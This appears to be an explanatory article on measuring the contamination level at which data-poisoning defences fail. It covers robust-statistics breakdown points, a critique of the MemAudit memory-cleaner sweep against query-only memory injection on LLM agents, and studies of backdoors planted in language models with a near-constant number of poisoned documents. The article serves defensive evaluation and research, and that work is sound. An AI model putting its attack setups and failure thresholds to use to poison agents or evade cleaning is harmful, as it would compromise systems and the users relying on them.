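# Contamination-ratio sweeps: finding the level of data poisoning at which a defence fails

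## Data poisoning, defences and the idea of a breakdown point

Data poisoning means placing harmful items in the data that a machine-learning system learns from or retrieves. An attacker with no access to a model may still post images on a site that developers scrape, edit a web page that ends up in a language model's training text, or send an AI customer-service agent a message that it will store and read again later. Developers have built many defences, but most work only up to some amount of poison. A contamination-ratio sweep is an experiment to find that amount. The tester first runs the defended system on data with no poison, then repeats the run with a larger share of poison each time until the defence fails, keeping everything else the same.

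Poison in training data acts through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each harmful example changes the weights slightly, and the effect remains after the developer deletes the data. Many agents built on language models also have a retrieved memory, which is a store of notes, past conversations or worked examples. For each new task, a search step copies the most relevant entries into the model's input. A bad entry in the store does not change the weights and does harm only on tasks for which it is retrieved, so one entry that is retrieved can do more harm than a hundred that never are.

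*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) updates the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. According to Cisco, whose staff worked on the update, the previous edition sorted attacks by the attacker's objective: breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity or compromising privacy. Poisoning is mostly used for the first two. An availability attack lowers overall accuracy, for example by mislabelling so many training images that the classifier becomes unreliable on everything. A backdoor, the best-known attack on integrity, is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A classifier with a backdoor might read every road sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker, which it misreads as speed limits. Ordinary testing exposes an availability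 attack quickly but usually misses a backdoor, because ordinary test images don't include the sticker.

### Defences and how testers score them

Data filtering removes suspicious items before training. Robust training keeps the data but changes the learning procedure so that a few items cannot have much influence, for instance by replacing an average with a median. Model repair tries to remove the planted behaviour from a trained model, by further training on clean examples or by cutting out parts of the network. Memory cleaning deletes or quarantines entries in an agent's memory. *MemAudit* (2026) describes one such cleaner. On a question-answering task with DeepSeek as the underlying model, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 10% after cleaning.

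Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted. Testers also need to measure clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on ordinary test cases that the attacker does not target. A memory cleaner that deletes the whole store may well bring the ASR to zero, but it also leaves the agent with no memory to use.

The quantity on the horizontal axis of a sweep is the contamination ratio,

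$$\rho = \frac{\text{poisoned items}}{\text{poisoned items} + \text{clean items}},$$

so 20 planted notes in a store with 980 genuine ones give ρ = 0.02. (For some attacks a plain count of poisoned items, or the frequency with which the system meets them, is the better variable.)

### The classical breakdown point

Decades ago, statisticians studied a simpler version of the problem, asking how many bad measurements a sample can contain before an estimate from it becomes worthless. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the "breakdown point", an idea from his 1968 doctoral thesis. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalled that he had been using a straight line to approximate the effect of slight contamination and needed to know how far he could trust the approximation. The breakdown point was the outer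 limit, the level of contamination at which the estimate could take any value. As a rule of thumb, he found the line very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

Hampel deliberately defined the breakdown point in the limit of infinitely large samples. He never felt the need for a general finite-sample definition, because "different needs require different definitions". David Donoho and Peter Huber gave one in 1983. In *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures* (2009), Huber wrote that the asymptotic form may have misled people, since the notion is most useful in small samples; with plenty of data and heavy contamination, a statistician can study the contamination itself. Somebody running a sweep counts items in a finite dataset, so the finite-sample version is the relevant one here.

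Let x be a sample of n numbers, T an estimator such as the mean, and B(x, m) the set of all samples that differ from x in at most m places. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state the Donoho–Huber breakdown point in a form equivalent to

$$\varepsilon^*(T,x)=\frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{m:\ \sup_{y\in B(x,m)}|T(y)-T(x)|=\infty\Big\}.$$

If an adversary can replace m of the n values in a sample with any values, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction m/n at which the adversary can change the estimate by an unlimited amount.

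Take the ten numbers

10, 14, 16, 18, 19, 21, 22, 24, 26, 30.

The ten values have a mean of 20 and a median of 20, halfway between 19 and 21. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 raises the mean to 119, and replacing it with a million raises the mean to 100,019. A single bad value can move the mean as far as the adversary likes, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/10 here and 1/n for a sample of size n.

The median is much harder to move. With four of the ten values at a million, the two middle numbers in the sorted list are still genuine. With five, the fifth number is genuine and the sixth is a million, so the median is halfway between them, and its breakdown point on this sample is 5/10.

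A trimmed mean lies in between. The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* defines it as the average of the values left after dropping a fixed share from each end of the sorted list. A 20% trimmed mean of our sample drops 10, 14, 26 and 30 and averages the other six, which again gives 20. It can discard two absurd values at the top, but a third stays in the average, so the breakdown point is 3/10. On clean, normally distributed measurements, trimming 10% from each end raises the variance of the estimate by about 6%. Defences against poisoning often cause a similar small loss of accuracy on clean data.

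Davies and Gather prove that no estimator can have a breakdown point above one half if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate. The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) give a short argument. If we add 1,000 to five of the ten numbers and leave the other five unchanged, the result is the original sample with five corrupted values. It is also what we would get by adding 1,000 to all ten numbers and then corrupting five. An estimator that survived five corruptions would have to stay near 20 and near 1,020 at once, and the same contradiction arises for any larger shift.

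Part of the literature reports the largest fraction of bad values that an estimator tolerates, instead of the smallest that breaks it. Under that convention, the mean has a breakdown point of 0, and Loh's course notes give the median ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋/n, which is 4/10 for our sample. Adding 1/n to these figures gives the smallest fraction that breaks the estimator. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, use another definition, in which the adversary adds bad values to the good ones. This is closer to planting notes in a memory store. Under this definition, the median of our ten numbers breaks when ten bad values are added, a ratio of 10/20.

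### Failure as a finite loss

By the classical standard, a median with four bad values out of ten has not broken down. But suppose the adversary replaces the four smallest numbers with four huge ones. The two middle values are then 26 and 30, so the median is 28, higher than nine of the ten original values. A user who needed the centre of the data to within two or three units would call that a failure. Klooster and Nielsen prove more generally that when all the contamination lies on one side, the median stays bounded but does not approach the true value, however large the sample grows.

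The difficulty is worse for defences against poisoning, because their scores, ASR and clean accuracy, lie between 0 and 100% and so cannot go to infinity. According to the 2003 lecture notes, a statistic with values in a bounded range trivially has breakdown point 1. Davies and Gather deliberately construct such a statistic by clipping a least-squares estimate so that it can never exceed the sample size. By this standard, even a defence that let every attack through would not count as having broken down.

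Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, noted that if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, |O| outliers among N examples change the measured error rate of any fixed classifier by at most 2|O|/N. With 1% contamination, the change is at most two percentage points. This guarantee does not apply to the unbounded losses used in practical training. Nor does a bound on average error protect against a backdoor, since a classifier can be right on nearly all the clean examples and still give the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. Lecué and Lerasle also adapted the definition of breakdown to machine learning, counting the outliers that a dataset can hold before the estimator's statistical performance deteriorates. For their estimator of a d-dimensional vector with noise variance σ², this number is of order σ²d.

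A more general repair is to state in advance how much movement counts as failure. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define, for a chosen amount η > 0,

$$\mathrm{BP}_\eta(T,x)=\frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{m:\ \text{some } y\in B(x,m)\ \text{has}\ |T(y)-T(x)|\ge\eta\Big\}.$$

This is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must replace to move the result by η. As η goes to infinity the formula turns back into the Donoho–Huber one. Ke and Avella Medina also run the question in the opposite direction and define the m-sensitivity, the largest shift that m replacements can produce. For our three estimators the worst attack is easy to find: take out the m smallest values and put in m enormous ones (or the mirror image, which does equal damage here because the sample is symmetric). The m-sensitivities are then:

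| Values replaced, out of 10 | Mean | 20% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | no limit | 3.7 | 3 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | 5 |
| 4 | no limit | no limit | 8 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

An estimator's threshold breakdown point is the contamination ratio at the first entry in its column that reaches the chosen η. With η = 1 it is 0.1 for all three estimators, so a user with that little tolerance gains nothing from the median. With η = 2 it is still 0.1 for the mean but 0.2 for the trimmed mean and the median, and at η = 4 it is 0.3 for both of those. Below η = 4 the median is ahead of the trimmed mean only from 1.5 to 1.7 and from 3 to 3.7 (at η = 3.5, for example, by 0.3 to 0.2). Above η = 5 the median is always ahead, at first by 0.4 to 0.3, and above η = 8 the estimators have their classical values of 0.1 for the mean, 0.3 for the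 trimmed mean and 0.5 for the median. The median's classical breakdown point is thus well above the trimmed mean's, but at many tolerances a user might actually have, their threshold breakdown points are equal.

Ke and Avella Medina present their threshold breakdown point as a way round the classical breakdown point, which they call "very pessimistic". But their measure can never be larger than the classical one, and in the table it is often much smaller. This is because an estimate that moves without limit has also moved by η. They keep the adversary as strong as before and broaden the definition of failure to include damage that a user would care about.

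The new measure depends on the data as well as on the estimator. If the largest number in our sample were 100 instead of 30, the median would still be 20 and its classical breakdown point would still be one half, but four bad values could move the median to 63 instead of 28. Ke and Avella Medina saw the same pattern in simulations with samples of 1,000 from normal, uniform and Cauchy distributions (the Cauchy produces frequent extreme values), where heavier tails tended to go with larger shifts and smaller thresholds.

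Davies and Gather had already considered replacing infinity with a large finite number, but objected that the definition would lose its simplicity. Their objection is reasonable, because the classical breakdown point leaves nothing for the user to choose, which makes estimators easy to compare, whereas a threshold breakdown point means little without its η. But the classical definition is uninformative when the score is bounded. If every value in our sample, genuine or bad, must lie between 0 and 40, the mean can never leave that range and its classical breakdown point becomes 1. The threshold version is still informative in this case, since an adversary needs to corrupt two of the ten values to move the mean by 4 and four of them to move it by 10.

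The same approach applies to ASR. An operator might decide that a memory cleaner has failed once ASR is 20 percentage points above its level without poison, or once clean accuracy has dropped by 5 points. Each rule sets a value of η, and the two may give different thresholds for the same defence. Only harmful changes should count, since a fall in ASR does no harm, and Ke and Avella Medina give one-sided definitions that fit this case.

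Their worked example with real data shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. It uses a trial of calcium and blood pressure with 10 men on calcium and 11 on placebo. The original data show no significant effect. With one of their robust estimators, changing a single man's reading is enough to produce a significant result at the 5% level, but no change to a single reading can do so at the stricter 0.1% level.

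### Worst cases and tested cases

Both formulas cover every replacement of m values. For ten numbers, the worst replacement can be found by hand, and Ke and Avella Medina derive an exact expression for a broad family of estimators that includes the mean and the median. No such expression is generally available for a large neural network behind a data filter, or for an agent with a memory store, so the tester runs a few attacks at a few ratios and records the lowest ratio at which the defence fails the criterion. Apart from chance variation, this ratio is never below the worst-case threshold, and it is above the threshold whenever an attack stronger than those tested was available.

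The gap can be wide even in a toy case. Suppose a tester corrupts our sample by replacing its largest values with a million. The median stays at exactly 20 until the fifth value is replaced, so for η = 1 the tester would report a threshold of 0.5. The true threshold is 0.1, because replacing just the smallest value with a million shifts the median by 1.5.

pyrobustlm's *Breakdown point in pictures*, a tutorial for a statistics package, contains a complete sweep of this kind. It fits straight lines to 200 points whose true slope is 1.5, and it replaces between 0 and 50% of the y-values, in steps of 5 percentage points, with numbers near 50. Each level has 25 repetitions. Ordinary least squares is already off at 5%. The Theil–Sen method, which takes the median of many slopes, holds until about 29% and then collapses, just where theory puts its breakdown point. Huber's M-estimator, which limits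 the pull of points far above or below the line, stays close to the true slope up to roughly 25%, although its theoretical breakdown point is zero: one bad point with an extreme x-value can ruin the fit, and the sweep never touched x. If a faulty sensor returned 999 for both coordinates instead of for y alone, the tutorial notes, the tolerance of Huber's estimator would drop from about 25% to essentially nothing.

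## A published sweep from start to finish: cleaning a poisoned agent memory

A tester can sweep contamination ratios on an AI agent as on a straight-line fit, although the results are harder to interpret. In May 2026 Tan, Yao and colleagues published MemAudit, a memory cleaner, and tested it at five contamination ratios on each of two tasks. Their sweep is small enough to go through in full, and it has several gaps that a tester can easily avoid with some planning.

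### How MemAudit chooses what to delete

Operators use MemAudit after an incident, when they have seen the agent do something harmful, have logs good enough to replay the event, and want to know which stored memories caused it.

For each harmful event, MemAudit takes one candidate memory out of the store, runs the retrieval step again and lets the model produce a new output. Let h(q, y) be 1 if the output y to the query q is harmful and 0 otherwise. The influence of memory m on this event is the reduction in harm,

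$$h(q,y)-h(q,y_{-m}),$$

where y₋ₘ is the output the agent gives without m. The original output was harmful, so the difference is 1 if deleting m prevents the harm and 0 if the harm happens anyway. Tan and colleagues' "counterfactual memory influence score" is built on this difference.

MemAudit also looks for memories that don't fit the rest of the store. It builds a graph of all the entries using text similarity and a language-inference model, which judges whether one passage supports or contradicts another. If forty notes put a customer's address in Leeds and one puts it in Lagos, the Lagos note should look anomalous.

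MemAudit combines the two signals into a single ranking with a weight α, where α = 1 uses only the replays and α = 0 uses only the graph. Tan and colleagues use α = 0.6. MemAudit finishes all its replays before it deletes anything, so the order of the events cannot affect the ranking. It then removes the most suspicious entries in one batch, and the testers run the agent again on what remains.

### The attack and the two tasks

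The poison comes from an attack that *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes for agents whose users share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user whose queries lead the agent to write misleading records into that memory, whereas earlier attacks needed direct write access to it. When another user later asks about the same subject, the agent retrieves those records as worked examples and repeats their reasoning.

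Tan and colleagues ran the attack on a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. The question-answering agent gets multiple-choice questions and retrieves the five stored entries whose wording is closest to the question. The attack succeeds if the agent answers a question containing a particular everyday word with a letter from E to H, none of which is an option. The shopping agent works through a simulated online shop in up to 15 steps. An attack on it succeeds only if a customer asks for one kind of product and the agent completes a purchase of the attacker's product.

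The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind the current frontier. For question answering, the testers kept all the genuine entries in the store and added poisoned ones. They say their results are averages over ten runs and give no error bars.

### The results

The question-answering sweep gave these attack success rates:

| Model | Before cleaning | After, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.50 |
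|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

For the shopping agent, the ratios were slightly different:

| Model | Before cleaning | After, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.15 | ρ = 0.24 | ρ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 96.7% |
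| DeepSeek | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% | 100% |

If a 20-point rise in ASR counts as failure, then on question answering MemAudit passes at 0.20 and fails at 0.25, and on shopping it passes at 0.15 and fails at 0.24. Tan and colleagues tested no ratios in between, so each threshold could be anywhere in its interval.

Dong and colleagues, who developed the attack, tested it by default at about the contamination ratio where MemAudit stops working, or above it. They mixed 10 attack queries with 30 ordinary ones on question answering, and 15 with 50 on shopping. If each query left one record, the contamination ratios would be 0.25 and 0.23. An attack query can leave several records, which would raise the ratios.

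Even below that level, the good results depend on the weight α. Tan and colleagues varied it at ρ = 0.20 on question answering and ρ = 0.15 on shopping, the highest ratios at which MemAudit passed. The ASR after cleaning was:

| Task and model | α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 46% | 43% | 34% | 0% | 29% | 32% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 33% | 29% | 0% | 19% | 34% |
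| Questions, DeepSeek | 49% | 36% | 24% | 10% | 22% | 28% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 47.2% | 41% | 36% | 0% | 31% | 48.3% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 34% | 29% | 0% | 39% | 46.1% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 50% | 35% | 31% | 0% | 40% | 45.6% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the two signals complement each other, and the table supports them. But the table also shows that the sweep's thresholds apply only to α = 0.6. With α at 0.4 or 0.8, the defence would have failed the 20-point criterion at these ratios in eleven of the twelve cases. An operator with a different agent and a different attack would not know in advance to use 0.6, and if Tan and colleagues chose that value using this same attack, their thresholds are optimistic.

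### Why dense poison is harder to clean

Tan and colleagues attribute the jump to redundancy among poisoned memories. Suppose one poisoned entry among the five retrieved is enough to mislead the agent. If the store has only one such entry, deleting it prevents the harm, so its influence is 1. If the agent retrieves two, deleting either leaves the other in place, so both have an influence of 0, the same as a genuine memory. The retrieval step may also replace the deleted entry with another poisoned one.

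The graph also becomes less useful. A few entries that state a false rule conflict with their neighbours, but when a quarter or half of the store repeats the rule, those entries agree with one another and form a cluster. In the consistency check, they then resemble what Tan and colleagues call an alternative "truth" more than they resemble errors.

This explanation is plausible for both signals and fits the direction of the results. But the tables contain only attack success rates, and other mechanisms can also produce a sudden jump. Testing the explanation directly would require the influence and anomaly scores of the poisoned entries at each ratio.

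### Rolling back instead

Past the threshold, Tan and colleagues consider the store broadly compromised and suggest rolling it back or sanitising all of it instead of looking for individual bad entries. Both options have drawbacks. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs on 150 cases in which a faulty memory had already led a shopping, travel or customer-support agent to a wrong answer. Wiping the store removed all the useful memories along with the faulty ones, and the agent then got the right answer in only 40.7% of cases.

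Their own method, a targeted rollback, follows the agent's records from each faulty memory to the conclusions and further memories derived from it, undoes those with no other support, and reruns the affected steps. It recovered the right answer in 85.3% of cases and kept all the genuine memories. But in 26.6% of the recovered cases, the failure came back when the agent used the repaired store again.

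This kind of rollback may not help an operator whose store is past MemAudit's threshold. Wang and colleagues assume that another tool has already identified the faulty memories, which MemAudit can no longer do when the poison is dense. Restoring an old snapshot avoids the need to identify them, but it works only if the operator has one from before the attack and knows roughly when the attack began. It also deletes any genuine memories the agent has stored since the snapshot.

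A recovery test in *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, also favours rollback and provenance, meaning a record of where each entry came from. The test plants 30 malicious entries in a store and scores each repair by

$$\mathrm{RC}=\text{harmonic mean}(\mathrm{ER},\mathrm{UR})\times\mathrm{RR},$$

where ER measures how much of the poison is gone, UR how much of the store's usefulness survives, and RR how well the repaired store resists the poison's return. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does wiping the store. Detectors that search for suspicious content scored just 0.036. They look for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets, so the result doesn't carry over directly to MemAudit, which looks for contradictions. When the malicious instruction sat inside an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source, no automatic method short of destroying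 the store removed any of the poison.

Wang and colleagues also tried a cleaner adapted from MemAudit. Even with help from the benchmark's answer key, it found only 31.1% of the faulty memories and recovered the right answer in 32% of cases. In 128 of the 150 cases, the store held a single faulty memory, which should be easy to clean according to Tan and colleagues. Although most of the faults were outdated, misfiled or badly summarised records rather than attacks, and the adaptation may have been weaker than the original, a store with few faulty memories is evidently not always easy to clean.

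### Gaps in the tables

Each row of the sweep has one figure for ASR before cleaning, although the number of poisoned entries changes from column to column. That figure can't apply to the whole row, because at ρ = 0 the store contains no poison and the attack can't be succeeding 70% of the time before cleaning. Tan and colleagues give the same figures in their tests of α, so the figures presumably come from ρ = 0.20 and ρ = 0.15.

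On some tasks, the undefended ASR changes a great deal with the mix. Dong and colleagues kept the number of attack queries fixed and raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100. ASR fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of medical records but stayed above 96% on shopping. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran the attack against a medical-records agent using GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was otherwise empty, and 6.67% of the time after they added six genuine entries, two of them about the patient under attack.

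How badly MemAudit fails is hard to judge without the undefended rate at each ratio. GPT-4o-mini's ASR on question answering goes from 50% "before" to 100% after cleaning at ρ = 0.50. The attack may already have succeeded every time at that ratio, or the cleaner may have raised the rate by deleting genuine memories that had been holding the attack back. At ρ = 0.25, the same model's ASR after cleaning is 40%. If the undefended rate there was 90%, MemAudit stopped more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded, but if it was 40%, cleaning did not reduce the ASR at all.

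DeepSeek's result on question answering at ρ = 0.20 is 10% in the main results and in the tests of α, but 0% in the sweep, where Tan and colleagues describe all three models as fully recovered. This discrepancy makes no difference under the 20-point criterion, but an operator who tolerated no successful attacks would put DeepSeek's threshold at or below 0.20 using the 10% figure and above 0.20 using the 0% figure.

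The discrepancy may be due to a single test question. Every question-answering figure in the sweep is a multiple of 10%, and every shopping figure is a multiple of 1/30 (83.3% is 25 out of 30). Dong and colleagues used 10 test questions and 30 test purchases. If Tan and colleagues did the same, a single run would produce figures like these. An average over ten runs would usually fall between these multiples, as the 32% and 49% in the tests of α do. So either the ten runs gave almost identical results at every ratio, or the sweep used fewer runs than the other experiments. A confidence interval would have been useful in either case.

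The sweep also covers only one trigger word for question answering and one product category for shopping. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, the attack's success rate on question answering ranged from 30% to 100% across nine trigger words, so another word might well give a different curve.

Finally, neither sweep table shows how many memories MemAudit removed. In a store with 60 genuine entries, adding 15 poisoned ones gives ρ = 0.20 and adding 20 gives ρ = 0.25. A cleaner that always deleted 15 entries could remove all the poisoned ones in the first case, but would leave at least five in the second, however well it ranked them. The count would also help to show how much the cleaning damaged the store. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that MemAudit may delete useful memories by mistake, but their sweep has no column for clean accuracy, so a reader cannot tell whether the zeros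 at low contamination came from removing a few bad entries or a large part of the store.

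## Choosing what to vary: fraction, count or exposure

Adding poison to a fixed set of clean items raises the poisoned fraction, the number of poisoned items and, usually, how often the system encounters poison. If the defence then fails, the sweep alone can't show which of these was responsible. This matters when somebody applies the result to a dataset of a different size. If a filter fails at 100 poisoned items in 10,000, an operator with a million items needs to know whether to expect failure at 100 poisoned items or at 10,000.

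### Ratios with the same name

Researchers use "poisoning rate" and "poisoning ratio" for several different quantities. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate how much poison an attacker needs to push a model into a chosen bad state, and they use two ratios. Their ε is poison divided by clean data, and their λ is the contamination ratio ρ under another name. The conversions are

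$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

| Poison as a share of the total | 1% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison relative to the clean data | 1.01% | 11.1% | 25% | 33.3% | 100% |

Measuring poison as a share of the total or of the clean data hardly changes the figure at 1%, but the difference matters at the levels where memory cleaners fail. On question answering, *MemAudit* passed at ρ = 0.20 and failed at ρ = 0.25, where ρ is the share of the total. Poison that makes up 20% of the total is equal to 25% of the clean data, so "25% poison" could describe either level.

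For classifiers, the poisoned share of the target class can matter more than a ratio taken over the whole dataset. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of altered images by the size of the whole dataset. It also describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. A clean-label attack on 1% of them alters 500 images, which is 10% of the target class. Such an attack can alter at most 10% of the training images, because the target class contains no more than that.

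The gap between the poisoned share of the dataset and the poisoned share of a class widens when classes differ in size. In *RPP* (2026), a poisoning rate of 0.3% was enough for an attack success rate above 95% on extremely imbalanced data. In a dataset of 10,000 images with only 50 in the rarest class, an attacker who relabels 30 images from other classes as the rarest class poisons 0.3% of the dataset but 37.5% of the images with that label.

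### Adding poison or replacing clean items

Lu and colleagues leave the clean data intact and add poison to it. Zhu and colleagues have the attacker alter some of the existing images, so the dataset stays the same size, and *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) has the same condition in its threat model. If we start with 1,000 clean items, the two procedures reach the same ρ with different amounts of both ingredients:

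| ρ | Adding: poisoned + clean | Replacing: poisoned + clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 111 + 1,000 | 100 + 900 |
| 0.20 | 250 + 1,000 | 200 + 800 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 500 + 500 |
| 0.80 | 4,000 + 1,000 | 800 + 200 |

When poisoned items replace clean ones, a drop in clean accuracy at ρ = 0.50 may come from the poison or from the loss of half the clean data. A run on only the remaining 500 clean items would help separate the two. In a memory store, replacement also removes genuine notes that would compete with the poison for retrieval, which probably helps the attacker.

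Adding poisoned examples makes the dataset larger, so training for a fixed number of epochs (complete passes through the data) takes more steps. The extra steps alone could change the result.

The choice between replacing clean examples and adding poisoned ones should depend on the attacker being studied. Replacement fits an attacker who tampers with a dataset before others download it, while addition fits a user who plants notes in an agent's memory or posts pages for a crawler to collect. If a paper reports the numbers of clean and poisoned examples for every run, readers can calculate whichever ratio they need.

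### The case for counting

Much of the earlier work on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the standard amount.

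The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, they compared the model's output with and without the trigger and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

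With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 or 500 it worked at every model size, and the final rise in perplexity was above 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives these shares of the training text:

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens, 600M model | Share of tokens, 13B model | Backdoor works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.00006% | No |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | Yes |
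| 500 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | Yes |

No single fraction separates the successes from the failures. Poisoning 0.00032% of tokens was enough in the 13-billion-parameter model, while more than four times that share was not enough in the 600-million-parameter model. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could hide the effect of dilution in that comparison. The extra runs at 600 million parameters hold model size fixed and point the same way. In those runs, 250 documents in the doubled dataset (0.0018% of tokens) worked, while 100 documents in the halved dataset (0.0028%) did not.

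Souly and colleagues got a similar result from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is at least 5% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

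Clean data did have a slight effect in fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they fitted

$$\mathrm{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. They warn against extrapolating far beyond the range they tested, because many other formulas behave similarly within it.

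*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the poisoned and clean counts separately in 161 fine-tuning runs and found that no backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up 49% of the data. The clean count affected how specific the successful backdoors were to their trigger. Most stayed confined to it when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, but most also activated without it when poisoned examples were in the majority.

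Souly and colleagues put no filter between the poison and the model, which is the main limitation of their result for somebody testing a defence. Their finding that the attack needs a constant count may not hold once a defence is added. MemAudit's consistency check, for instance, probably depends on the ratio of false to genuine notes.

### The case for fractions

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, expect the number of poisoned examples a defence can tolerate to grow with the size of the training set, N. They conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples, up to a constant factor, where n is the smallest number of clean examples from which the most data-efficient learning method could get a given test case right with reasonable probability. At that level, a random sample of n training examples contains about one poisoned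 example on average.

Suppose a shop has 100 product codes, each in one category, and a learner can learn a code's category only from examples of that code. The training set has N = 10,000 random examples, so each code appears about 100 times. A random draw of 100 clean examples has a 63% chance of including any particular code, so n is about 100 and N/n is about 100.

An attacker can spoil the prediction for one code by giving 50 of its 100 copies the same wrong category. The two categories are then tied, and no defence that relies on these data can tell which is right. Wang and colleagues count each relabelling as a removal and an insertion, so this attack has size 100, in line with N/n. If the shop collects 20,000 examples of the same codes, each code has 200 copies and the attacker must relabel 100 of them, which is twice as many as before but still 0.5% of the data.

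Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for this kind of pure memorisation, for an easier matching task, and for classes whose features follow normal distributions, but not for neural networks in general. They also show that if the conjecture holds, an existing defence called Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible. This defence splits the training data into k separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so a poisoned item can corrupt only one model.

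With k = 250 on CIFAR-10, each model gets 200 images. If 150 models vote for the right class and 100 for one wrong class, an attacker has to turn 25 votes to force a tie, so 24 poisoned items can't change the result. With twice as much data, the defender could train 500 models on 200 images each and withstand 49 poisoned items if the votes split in the same proportion. With 250 models, the defender would still withstand only 24, unless the larger parts made the models more accurate. So whether the defence fails at a constant count or a constant fraction of poisoned items depends partly on how the tester sets k.

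The conjecture also gives a reason to look for learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues used better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) to reach the same accuracy with about half as many CIFAR-10 images per model. They could then train about twice as many models, and the defence withstood roughly twice as much poison.

Souly and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because N/n is a ceiling on what the best defence could tolerate, and ordinary training may fail far below it. The product codes also suggest why a backdoor can need a constant count. If the extra 10,000 examples cover 100 new codes, N and n both double. Each old code still has about 100 copies, so 50 wrong labels are still enough. Clean text without the trigger phrase is rather like the examples of new codes, since it gives the model little evidence about what should follow the trigger.

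Attacks that simply lower a model's general quality are a better fit for the fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction of the tokens on which they trained language models and measured the damage on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

where ε is now the poisoned share of the training tokens. Under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so doubling the poison would quadruple the damage, but the fitted exponents were not whole numbers. Both C and a also changed with model size and over the course of training.

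The power law alone doesn't show that the fraction matters rather than the count. Halder and colleagues compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same token budget, and at a fixed budget the count and fraction rise together. It would still make sense for dilution to help here, because clean and corrupted text compete to shape the same ordinary predictions.

### When clean data strengthens the attack

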